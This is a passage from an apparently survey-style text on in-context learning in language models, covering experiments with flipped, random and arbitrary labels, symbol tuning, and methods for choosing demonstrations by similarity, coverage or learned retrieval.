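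The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. It would have fallen to 9.7% if the model had reversed all its answers. The lowest accuracy in Google's PaLM family, base models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, was 31%. The GPT-3 base models, including the largest, fell to about chance and no further, so the flipped labels cancelled what these models had learned about the label words without replacing it. Lu and colleagues therefore class even the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as a "small" model. The accuracy of the smallest models in the other families barely changed and often stayed above chance with every label flipped.

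Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override what was learned in pretraining emerges with scale. The PaLM results are the best evidence for this, because the three PaLM models share the same training data and procedure. The OpenAI results are weaker evidence, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models and text-davinci-002 also differs from GPT-3 in its training. The effect of scale also depends on the task. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, models of every size followed the flipped labels, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps "subjective" and "objective" are weaker cues than "positive" and "negative".

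### Labels that mean nothing

A model that fails to follow flipped labels might be unable to learn from the pairs, or it might learn from them but still rely more on the usual meanings of the label words. To tell these apart, Lu and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Nothing in pretraining connects "foo" with complaints about films, so the model can only learn the connection from the demonstrations. Here the answer key uses the new labels, so a high score means the model learned the pairs.

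Removing the real labels reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On a natural language inference dataset, PaLM scored at about chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. OpenAI's Codex models, which were trained on code, showed a similar jump, from about chance in the two smaller models to over 80% in code-davinci-002. The largest GPT-3 model was again an exception, losing more accuracy on many tasks than the smaller GPT-3 models.

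The gap between the two tests was widest in mid-sized models. On SST-2, text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with the foo/bar rule than with the flipped rule when both were scored on the rule in the prompt. The model could learn a rule from the pairs but could not use "positive" to mean "negative".

Learning that "foo" means "negative" is still modest, because the model can already tell bad reviews from good ones and only has to learn the new name. Lu and colleagues showed how much this learning depends on that existing ability by replacing words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt. When they replaced every word, even the largest models fell to chance on almost every dataset.

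Another experiment used numbers instead of words. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and the label indicated whether a hidden weighted sum of them exceeded a hidden threshold. After 16 demonstrations per label, code-davinci-002 was 19 percentage points more accurate than random guessing, while the smaller Codex models were at most 9 points more accurate. This is task learning in the strict sense, because the models couldn't have learned the weights in pretraining. However, the three PaLM models did about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers, despite their different sizes.

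### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Google also had an instruction-tuned version of each PaLM model, called Flan-PaLM, so Lu and colleagues could compare the two directly. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and almost caught up with PaLM-62B. But instruction tuning made the models worse at following flipped labels. Even at 540 billion weights and with every label flipped, no Flan-PaLM model followed the flipped labels often enough to score below chance. Instruction tuning had improved the models' ability to learn new labels, but it had strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of familiar labels even more.

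This may not apply to all instruction tuning. The model that followed flipped labels so well, text-davinci-002, belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family, which was also trained to follow instructions. The effect seems to depend on the kind of training. Flan-PaLM's training prompts contained instructions and meaningful labels, so the model could usually answer without using the demonstrations.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed that shortcut in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts from 22 datasets, after deleting the instructions and replacing the real labels with arbitrary symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. To predict the last label in such a prompt, the model has to work out from the demonstrations what each symbol stands for.

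They then tested the models with flipped labels, on datasets that neither round of training had used. They flipped the answer key too, so a high score means that the model follows the prompt, unlike in Lu and colleagues' test. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance. Afterwards they scored 26.5 points higher at 8 billion weights, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, which brought the average up to only about chance. On a few datasets the tuned models clearly beat chance, which no Flan-PaLM model had done before. On ordinary prompts with instructions and real labels, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9 to 57.6% and slightly improved that of the larger models.

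### Separating task recognition from task learning

Correct demonstrations allow both task recognition and task learning. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed prompts that allow only one or the other. They used 16 classification datasets and base models from the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT and LLaMA families, with 350 million to 175 billion weights.

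| Setting | Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | correct, in ordinary words | recognition and learning |
| Random | ordinary words, drawn by chance | recognition |
| Abstract | numbers, letters or symbols, paired consistently | learning |

They define task recognition by what the model would not need. If it relies on recognition alone, its prediction depends on the inputs and the labels as two separate collections:

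p_θ(y | x_q, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p_θ(y | x_q, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis, even if the reviews are paired with the wrong words. In the abstract setting, Pan and colleagues removed every hint about the task from the prompt except the pairing of inputs and labels. They also drew a new pairing of classes and symbols for each query, because models tended to associate "0" with "negative" even before seeing any demonstrations.

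Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Recognizing the task required neither a large model nor many demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from additional demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. LLaMA-65B also improved, but its accuracy with abstract labels stayed below its accuracy with correct ordinary ones. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels was small for small models and widened with model size and more demonstrations, because random labels give a model no mapping to learn.

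The experiments don't perfectly separate task recognition from task learning. Random labels in a two-label task are right half the time. With abstract labels, a model may recognise sentiment from the reviews alone and learn only which symbol stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues concede that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. The curve for abstract labels was flatter on natural language inference, where the model can't rely on such a familiar distinction.

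Their result for the largest GPT-3 also seems to conflict with that of Lu and colleagues, who found the same model poor at learning foo/bar labels. The two studies used different prompts, datasets and label symbols, and neither shows which difference explains the discrepancy.

The two abilities can interfere with each other during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, applied the random and abstract tests to copies of models saved at successive points in training. Often one score rose while the other fell, and in some models this happened in more than half of the intervals between saved copies. Models with a stronger trade-off tended to end up worse at ordinary in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59, and the trade-off was weaker in larger models. This may be one reason large models can do both, though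 a correlation across a handful of models is weak evidence.

### Flipped labels in newer language models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations and the ordinary answer key. These are the accuracies on SST-2, where chance is 50%:

| Model | No demonstrations | Eight correct | Eight flipped |
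|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 63.8 | 90.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 91.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1 | 90.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6 | 93.1 | 63.0 |

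Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the meaning of their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero in every condition. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label of the same query. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy results are more mixed. Flipped demonstrations lowered accuracy by 30 points or more for most of these models, so the models were using the pairs. Only the Llama base model fell clearly below chance, and its instruction-tuned version scored 10 points higher, in line with what Lu and colleagues found for PaLM.

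The experiment also stopped while scores were still falling. With one, two, four and eight flipped demonstrations, the Llama base model scored 78.5, 83.4, 66.4 and 37.4%. Lu and colleagues used 32. Every prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which the flipped demonstrations contradict. A model that follows the instruction may still be able to learn the flipped rule.

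Demonstrations with flipped labels can still be better than none. On a dataset of question pairs, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.6% with no demonstrations, 71.6% with eight flipped ones and 78.4% with eight correct ones. As in Min and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain did not depend on the labels being correct.

Wang and colleagues also ran a flipped-label test on the models of about a billion weights from their random-label experiment above. These are transformers, the usual attention-based design; state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary updated token by token; and hybrids of the two. The researchers flipped the answer key along with the demonstrations, so the flipped labels counted as correct. All the models beat their zero-shot scores, including Mamba2 (a state-space model) and Zamba2 (a hybrid), which had gained almost nothing from ordinary,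 correctly labeled demonstrations. Transformers improved most as demonstrations were added.

Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and Krishna Kumar's comes from how they are scored. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B in the table scored 92.8% on the ordinary key, which is 7.2% on a flipped key. With flipped demonstrations, it scored 52.1% on the ordinary key, or 47.9% on the flipped key. That is a gain of 40.7 points by Wang and colleagues' measure, but by Lu and colleagues' the model is at chance and has learned no rule. A positive gain on a flipped key shows that the demonstrations moved a model away from its pretraining, but only a score above chance shows that they moved it to the new rule.

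Liu's experiments also suggest that when demonstrations and pretraining disagree, the network first computes the right answer and then replaces it with the label from the prompt. In one test, all the demonstrations had the label "cat", and the query described a dog. Liu converted the hidden states at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B into a prediction, as if the network ended there. The prediction was "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14.

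The position of a correct label also mattered. One correct demonstration directly before the query restored accuracy from 0 to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect.

### When the expectation from pretraining is wrong

In the flipped-label tests, a model scores higher on the ordinary key by not following the prompt's labels. But pretraining can also cause errors. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, may say a peacock has two legs even if the picture shows three. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses images edited like this in five tasks, such as naming the colour of an animal or the shape of a traffic sign. The demonstrations have correct answers, so there is no mapping shift. The prompt and the key follow the same rule, and only what the model learned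 in pretraining conflicts with it.

Sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy on the edited images by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-weight Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion version. On ordinary images, where the expectation is right, accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 for the smaller. If the demonstrations had taught only the answer format, accuracy should have risen similarly on both kinds of image. The 4- and 8-billion versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited images. This fits the pattern with model size in the text experiments.

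The demonstrations did not give the models an ability they lacked. When the researchers asked how many plain shapes were in pictures of 8 to 16 shapes, demonstrations improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others, including 10 and 15. Expectations about animals did not interfere in this task, and the models were bad at counting that high.

### Why these results differ from Min and colleagues'

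Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of task, model, measure and wrong labels, and much less from conflicting data.

Random labels lower GPT-NeoX's accuracy by only 3 points on SST-2, from 88.3% to 84.9%, but by 25 points on TREC, from 67.4% to 42.6%. Knowing English is enough to sort praise from complaint under the labels "positive" and "negative", but TREC's categories belong to a particular scheme, and a model needs correctly labeled examples to learn where their boundaries are. An average over datasets combines these two kinds of task with others on which the model is guessing whatever the labels are.

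Size explains less of the gap than it first seems to, because Min and colleagues included the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, but in Lu and colleagues' tests that model behaved like a small one. This also helps explain why *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that sensitivity rises with size up to about 6 billion weights and then levels off. Its largest model was also GPT-3, so it did not include the models that followed flipped labels most readily. Pan and colleagues' results agree with Min and colleagues' for small models and few demonstrations, but a gap between correct and random labels appears with larger models and more demonstrations.

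Accuracy and macro-F1 can change by very different amounts even on the same answers. For the comments about race, accuracy fell by 23 points and macro-F1 by less than one. Min and colleagues reported macro-F1 for classification, and half of their combinations of model and method used the channel method, which is less sensitive to labels. Both choices make labels look less important, although macro-F1 also avoids counting a change in label proportions as lost skill.

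Random labels are a much gentler test than entirely wrong ones. On SST-2, GPT-NeoX lost 3 points with random labels and 18 with entirely wrong ones. Min and colleagues had already seen signs of this when they tested wrong labels, but their result for random labels is better known.

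## Demonstrations that resemble the individual query

Most of the experiments so far drew their demonstrations at random and then altered the labels, the inputs or the layout. But two random sets of correctly labelled examples from the same dataset can give quite different results even without such changes. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, GPT-3 labelled the SST-2 test sentences once with each of five random sets of demonstrations and scored 94.6, 95.0, 95.8, 93.9 and 86.9%. Four of these scores lie within 1.9 points of each other, so most of the range comes from one bad set. Five draws are too few to estimate how often such a set comes up.

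The researchers' remedy was to choose demonstrations separately for each query, by their similarity to it.

### Finding the nearest examples

The method is called KATE, after the k-nearest-neighbour search it relies on. It has five steps:

1. Take a pool of labelled examples, normally a training set, and convert each input xᵢ into an embedding vᵢ with a sentence encoder, a separate network much smaller than GPT-3. This has to happen only once.
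2. When a query x_q arrives, convert it into an embedding v_q with the same encoder.
3. Score every example in the pool by its closeness to the query, using either the negative distance −‖v_q − vᵢ‖ or the cosine similarity (v_q · vᵢ) / (‖v_q‖ ‖vᵢ‖).
4. Keep the k examples with the highest scores.
5. Write them out with their labels, nearest first, add the query, and have GPT-3 complete the prompt.

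The encoder processes only the inputs, so the labels don't affect which demonstrations are chosen. The researchers used RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, as their basic encoder and also tried versions of it trained further on other datasets. The order of the demonstrations mattered little. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 41.6% with the nearest example first and 42.8% with it last, while on two other question sets nearest-first did slightly better.

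### How much the KATE results support

The researchers first tested the idea on 100 items from Natural Questions. GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to 46% of them with the 10 nearest examples and to 31% with the 10 farthest. With so few questions, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points (treating the two sets of answers as independent), so the true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 28 points. The gap probably overstates the gain over random selection, because the farthest examples are an unusually poor choice.

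The full test set of 3,600 questions gives firmer evidence. Given 64 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 40.0% with the nearest examples and 28.6% with random ones (standard deviation 0.3 over repeated draws). But the result depends on the encoder. On TriviaQA, another question set, GPT-3 scored 57.5% with the nearest examples chosen by the basic encoder, slightly below the 59.2% it scored with random ones. Using an encoder further trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing raised the score to 62.4%.

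For sentiment, the researchers took three demonstrations per query from SST-2 and tested on 25,000 film reviews from another dataset, IMDB. KATE scored 91.99%, and random selection averaged 87.95% with a standard deviation of 2.74 over five draws. The large test set makes each score precise but doesn't reduce the variation between sets of demonstrations. On this task KATE does better than a typical random set and avoids the bad ones, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations above the random average. If the scores of random sets are roughly normally distributed, about one random set in 14 would do at least as well. Two of the other encoders scored 90.2% and 90.4%, less than one standard deviation above the average.

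The clearest gain came on ToTTo, a task in which the model writes a sentence describing highlighted cells of a table. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference sentence, rose from 28.4 with random examples to 40.3 with KATE, a gain of more than five standard deviations. For a table listing a basketball player's average points, rebounds and assists, KATE retrieved two other players' tables with sentences reporting the same three statistics, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence of the same form. With random examples, GPT-3 mentioned only the points and added a university that was not in the table.

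### Letting the neighbours vote

When demonstrations are retrieved for their similarity to the query, a model might score well just by repeating the most common label in its prompt, since the nearest examples to a positive review may be nearly all positive. To test this, the researchers left GPT-3 out and predicted the majority label among the nearest SST-2 examples. On IMDB this method scored 50.2%, about chance level, and the result was similar with one neighbour and with three.

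A model that just repeated the majority label would therefore have scored about 50%, not 92%. The control also shows that RoBERTa's neighbours resembled the query in some way other than sentiment, perhaps in wording or subject, so GPT-3 must have judged the query's sentiment on its own.

The control does not rule out copying in general. With an encoder already trained on SST-2's labels, the vote scored 92.46% and KATE 93.43%, so GPT-3 added only about one point. On Natural Questions, copying the answer of the nearest training question was right 24.0% of the time. Some of KATE's 11-point gain there may come from prompts that contain the answer. For example, when the question asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, one retrieved question mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia, and the correct answer was Olympia. But KATE scored 40.0%, so copying can't explain all of its accuracy.

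*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), a study of language models as text annotators, repeats the comparison with newer models. The vote matched or beat both language models when all the retrieved examples had the same label. The models did better when the examples had at least four different labels or when the two leading labels were nearly tied.

### Retrievers trained on the model's own success

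A sentence encoder finds examples that look like the query, but these are not necessarily the ones that help a particular model answer it. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises similarity search for ignoring what the model already knows. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, had already trained a retriever, EPR, on a direct measure of how helpful examples are.

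They started with a training example whose correct output y is known and collected 50 candidate demonstrations with similar outputs. They then put each candidate e alone in front of the input x and measured how probable the language model found the correct output:

s(e) = p_θ(y | e, x)

The five candidates with the highest s became positive examples and the five with the lowest became negative ones. Many such cases were used to train two small encoders, one for queries and one for demonstrations, so that a query's embedding lies close to the embeddings of demonstrations that helped and far from the others. At test time, the search is as fast as KATE's because choosing demonstrations no longer requires the language model.

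"Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning" tests EPR on semantic parsing, which translates ordinary sentences into a formal language. In the MTOP dataset, for example, the request "call Zoey's wife" has to become a nested command that looks up a contact by relationship and then creates a call. The percentages below are the share of correct outputs from GPT-Neo, a base model with 2.7 billion weights. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

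| How the demonstrations were chosen | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Nearest sentence embeddings | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| By s(e), using the correct output | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

The last row requires knowing the answer in advance, so it is not a usable method, but it shows how much room was left for better selection.

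The gap between random and similar examples is far larger here than in sentiment analysis. GPT-Neo is unlikely to have learned these command languages in pretraining, so it has to get the commands from the demonstrations, and random demonstrations seldom contain the right ones. To check how closely the outputs followed the prompt, Rubin and colleagues blanked out names and other details and compared what remained. On MTOP, 84.5% of the outputs had the same structure as one of the demonstrations, and 71.6% of those were correct, compared with 23.4% of the outputs with a new structure.

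Examples chosen with GPT-Neo also worked well for larger models. GPT-3 scored 62.6% on MTOP with EPR and 52.5% with BM25. Other results suggest that this transfer has limits. In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022) trained a selection policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding choices that led to correct answers. The policy improved GPT-2's performance by 5.8% on average on tasks it had not been trained on, but the gain was smaller with larger GPT-3 models.

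A newer approach chooses demonstrations using the language model's gradients, which measure how small changes would affect its output. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports that two versions of this method outperformed selection by relevance or similarity by an average of 8% and 11% across six datasets with DeepSeek-7B. Ten examples chosen this way did as well as the 150 examples nearest to the query.

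### When the nearest examples repeat one another

KATE and EPR score each example separately, so they can pick several that are nearly the same. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023) illustrates the problem with the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The nearest examples in the pool are requests to add a meeting with Jim tomorrow and to add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow. These are paraphrases of each other, and neither shows the command for finding someone's manager. An example about a meeting with Doug and his boss next week is less similar to the query but shows that command.

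Their solution starts from a different measure of similarity, BERTScore-Recall or BSR. It compares the query with an example token by token. For each query token i, it finds the most similar token in the example and adds up the results:

BSR(x_q, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · zⱼ)

Here qᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of tokens in the query and the example z, and wᵢ is a weight. To choose a whole set Z, they let each query token take its best match from any example in the set:

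cover(x_q, Z) = Σᵢ wᵢ max over z in Z of maxⱼ (qᵢ · zⱼ)

A program builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one that raises the total most. Once the set contains a meeting with Jim, a paraphrase adds almost nothing, but an example with a boss in it adds a lot. These are the scores with eight demonstrations, from Codex on the first two rows and GPT-Neo on the others:

| Task | Random | Cosine similarity | BSR | BSR, chosen as a set |
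|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic parsing, average | 20.7 | 53.4 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 60.6 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 41.9 | 44.0 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| Paraphrase detection (PAWS) | 48.0 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 86.9 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 61.5 |

Choosing demonstrations as a set helps mainly in semantic parsing, where an answer has several parts and no single example may contain them all. On SST-2 it did much worse than random selection, because looking for examples that cover the query's remaining words can favour ones that are barely relevant as a whole. Ordinary cosine similarity also did worse than random selection there, which is a reason for caution about KATE's gain on IMDB, although the model, encoder and test reviews were all different.

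Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, chose examples that cover pieces of the answer instead of words in the query. The answer is a program that is unknown at test time, so a smaller model first drafts several candidates. The method then looks for examples containing fragments of those drafts, starting with the largest fragments. On a version of SMCalFlow whose test requests combine two domains, such as calendar events and an organisation's staff, Codex's accuracy rose from 50.3% with the most similar examples to 73.5%. On ordinary test requests, which resemble the training data, it rose from 81.7% to 86.0%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 test examples per run.

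The method depends on the smaller model's drafts. When the pool contained no cross-domain examples, that model could not draft cross-domain programs, and accuracy was 0.3%, against 17.0% for plain similarity. Levy and colleagues also tried choosing examples that together cover the query's words, which needs no drafts and scored 35.3% with the same pool. On the synthetic dataset COVR-10, choosing the most similar examples scored 61.8%, random selection 69.4%, and covering the query's words 78.1%.

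Diversity can also mean choosing examples that differ from one another, whatever the query contains. This helped less than covering the query's words in most of Levy and colleagues' tests. Mixing similar and varied examples often works well. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies identifying relations between entities in text, reports the best results from combining generated examples close to a given one with more varied retrieved ones. But none of these additions improved on a single example for the largest model, Gemma3-12B. Schoch and Ji cite a comparison of similarity, diversity and a mixture of the two in which no strategy was best on every dataset.

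In classification, the labels can be redundant too. If one class is much more common than the others, all the nearest examples may belong to it. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) notes that the model might then repeat that class and ignore the query.

### The gain over random selection in recent models

Similar examples still help when the prompt contains few of them and the task is to sort texts into the categories of a particular scheme. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* compares the examples nearest to the query with the same number of random ones, using two language models and the development and test splits of three datasets. Random selection scored significantly lower in all twelve comparisons. The gap shrank when the researchers removed examples from the same source as the query, such as the same manifesto.

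They also tried random examples spread evenly over the categories. The nearest examples still did better on two of the three datasets, but the difference was not consistent on the third. Retrieval may help there partly by providing a good selection of labels. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotion, choosing examples by either word overlap or embeddings beat random selection at almost every number of examples tested.

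The gains are smaller on harder extraction and generation tasks. *STAYKATE* (Zhu, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 with eight demonstrations to pick out entities such as materials, chemicals and diseases in scientific text. KATE raised F1, which macro-F1 averages over labels, from 0.57 to 0.60, from 0.65 to 0.68 and from 0.69 to 0.70 on three datasets. The pool held only 170 to 200 labelled sentences, so even the nearest one could be quite different from the query. KATE's own results on Natural Questions also suggest that pool size matters, since its score rose steadily as the pool grew from 1,000 to 70,000 questions.

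*Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tests how well Llama-3.3-70B defines words from the Mainz dialect. Accuracy was 6.27% without demonstrations, 7.67% with 10 random ones and 9.24% with the 50 entries closest in spelling to the query word. Because the numbers of examples differ, it is unclear how much of the last gain came from similarity. The model failed on more than 90% of words in every condition.

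The advantage of similar demonstrations shrinks as prompts get longer. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), retrieving similar examples far outperformed random selection with short prompts, but the gap narrowed as examples were added, and on generation tasks retrieval sometimes did worse. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports a broader test with 64 examples, 18 datasets and three models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing the most similar examples was significantly better than random selection in only 5 of 54 cases, three of them classification tasks, when chance alone would produce one or two. The translation and summarisation tests had only three runs per setting, so they could have missed small gains.

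One reason for the convergence is that a large random sample already contains most of what a search would find. The researchers found that the embeddings of 64 examples covered over 80% of the volume spanned by the full dataset on almost every task.

In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared similarity selection with random selection, using up to 200 demonstrations and two Gemini models. On TREC with 50 fine-grained question types, similarity selection hardly improved after 50 examples, because each added neighbour was less similar to the query. Random selection kept improving but was still behind at 200. It came close to similarity selection on natural language inference, maths word problems and choosing software tools. A prompt with only the 20 nearest examples and a large fixed set of random ones matched or beat the strongest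 method, so a few close neighbours account for most of the benefit of similarity selection.

On multi-step reasoning problems, similar demonstrations can hurt performance. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters up to 128 demonstrations, with worked solutions for the reasoning tasks. On BANKING77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 categories, the demonstrations nearest to the query consistently beat the farthest. On competition problems in geometry and number theory, and on questions about detective novels, the nearest demonstrations did worse than the farthest ones or an unselected set.

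In one geometry example, the query asks for a length in a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. A near neighbour in the embedding space also has right-angled triangles, labelled points and a missing length, but its solution depends on 60-degree angles, which the query does not have. A model that follows those steps goes wrong. The encoder compares only the questions, and similar questions can need different methods.

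This does not apply to all mathematics. In the table above, cosine similarity beat random selection by 3.4 points on GSM8K, which contains simpler word problems. Gupta and colleagues also used only eight examples and put the most similar one next to the query, while Chung and colleagues put it first, farthest from the query. Neither study separates the effects of these differences from the effect of problem difficulty.

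Similar examples can also lead a model to copy their answers. *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about long documents, giving it two examples first. On one dataset, the model scored 33.9% with the most similar examples, 35.6% with random ones and 35.9% with the least similar. The paper suggests that the model copied answers from the most similar examples, which were usually wrong for the new document, but the differences are small and the paper did not test this explanation.

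*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) compared 60 sets of five demonstrations in each of seven robot control tasks. Within tasks, the correlation between a set's similarity to the test scenes and the robot's success averaged only 0.10. However, the study estimated each set's success from just 10 attempts, and chance variation in those attempts accounts for at least 73% of the differences in success between sets. That much noise would hide even a moderate effect of similarity.

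## Correct demonstrations drawn from a different kind of input

Similarity search relies on the pool containing the right kind of examples, and often it doesn't. Someone may have labelled product reviews but need labels for film reviews, or have labelled newspaper English but receive posts written in dialect. Every demonstration is then correct but comes from a different kind of input than the query. The effect of this input shift ranges from a loss of over 40 points to a clear gain.

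### Correct demonstrations and useful ones

Qiu and colleagues separate two properties of a demonstration. It is correct if its label is the one that the task's rule g assigns to its input, so yᵢ = g(xᵢ). It is useful if it lowers the model's error rate:

utility of demonstration i = (error rate without i) − (error rate with i)

A demonstration's utility is how much including it lowers the model's error rate, averaged over queries from some distribution Q. Whether a demonstration is correct depends only on its input and label, but its utility also depends on Q and on the other demonstrations in the prompt. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of film reviews with eight demonstrations in its prompt, and 8% without the one about a kettle. The kettle review has a utility of −2 percentage points for film reviews, even if its label is correct. Its utility may well be positive for queries about kitchenware.

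Qiu and colleagues replace a growing share of the demonstrations in the prompt with altered examples that are still correct, keep the queries unchanged, and measure accuracy.

### Film reviews turned into their opposites

For sentiment, Qiu and colleagues used the SST-2 edits described earlier, such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", which is labeled "negative". Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% were edited. An instruction to do sentiment analysis followed every sentence, so the models were unlikely to mistake the task. They ran each condition with 100 random draws. All the zero-shot scores are multiples of 1/110, so the test set probably has only about 110 sentences.

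These are the accuracies on ordinary, unedited queries. The last column comes from a control in which neutral facts replaced all the demonstration inputs.

| Model | No demonstrations | 32 original | 32 edited | 32 neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
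| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Qiu and colleagues write in their discussion that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 96.4% and 98.2%, but their full results show that these are the zero-shot scores. Relative to their scores with 32 unedited demonstrations, the two models lost 43 and 33 points. The zero-shot comparison is more telling because it shows that 32 correct examples left Llama-2-7B almost 40 points worse off than no examples.

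Scores fell faster as the share of edited examples grew. Llama-2-7B scored 98.5% with a quarter of them edited, still better than zero-shot, then 95.0% with half, 80.3% with three quarters and 56.9% with all. Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.9% with three quarters edited and lost another 25 points when the remaining original reviews were edited too.

Smaller models generally lost more than larger ones in the same family, though Llama-2-70B lost more than Llama-2-13B. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models lost less than a point. Every model in the table scored above 96% with no demonstrations, so adding them could raise its score by less than four points but could lower it by much more.

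### Negation or distance

An edited sentence still contains the word "wonderful", together with a "can't" that reverses it. A model that gives the "can't" too little weight treats the sentence as praise labelled "negative". If it misses the reversal in most of the edited sentences, the prompt is, for that model, much like one with flipped labels. Qiu and colleagues similarly think that when many demonstrations contain a reversal, the model may treat reversing as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary reviews. Misreading the negation would also explain why larger models are less affected here, although they follow flipped labels more readily, since the label matches the sentence if a model reads the negation properly.

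The neutral facts test the alternative explanation, that the edited sentences do harm simply because they are unlike the queries. Sentences such as "The sun rises in the east" have nothing to do with films and are surely further from the queries than a review with one changed word, yet they did much less damage to most models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1% with them and 66.0% with the edited reviews. Llama-2-7B did lose 14 points with the neutral facts, so irrelevant inputs can still hurt an old, small model, as they hurt GPT-J when Min and colleagues gave it random news sentences.

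A variation on the edits supports the same conclusion. Qiu and colleagues wrote longer versions that added a clause about everything the speaker had seen over the years, which made the edited sentence look less like the original. When only a small share of the prompt was edited, these longer versions did less harm than the short edits.

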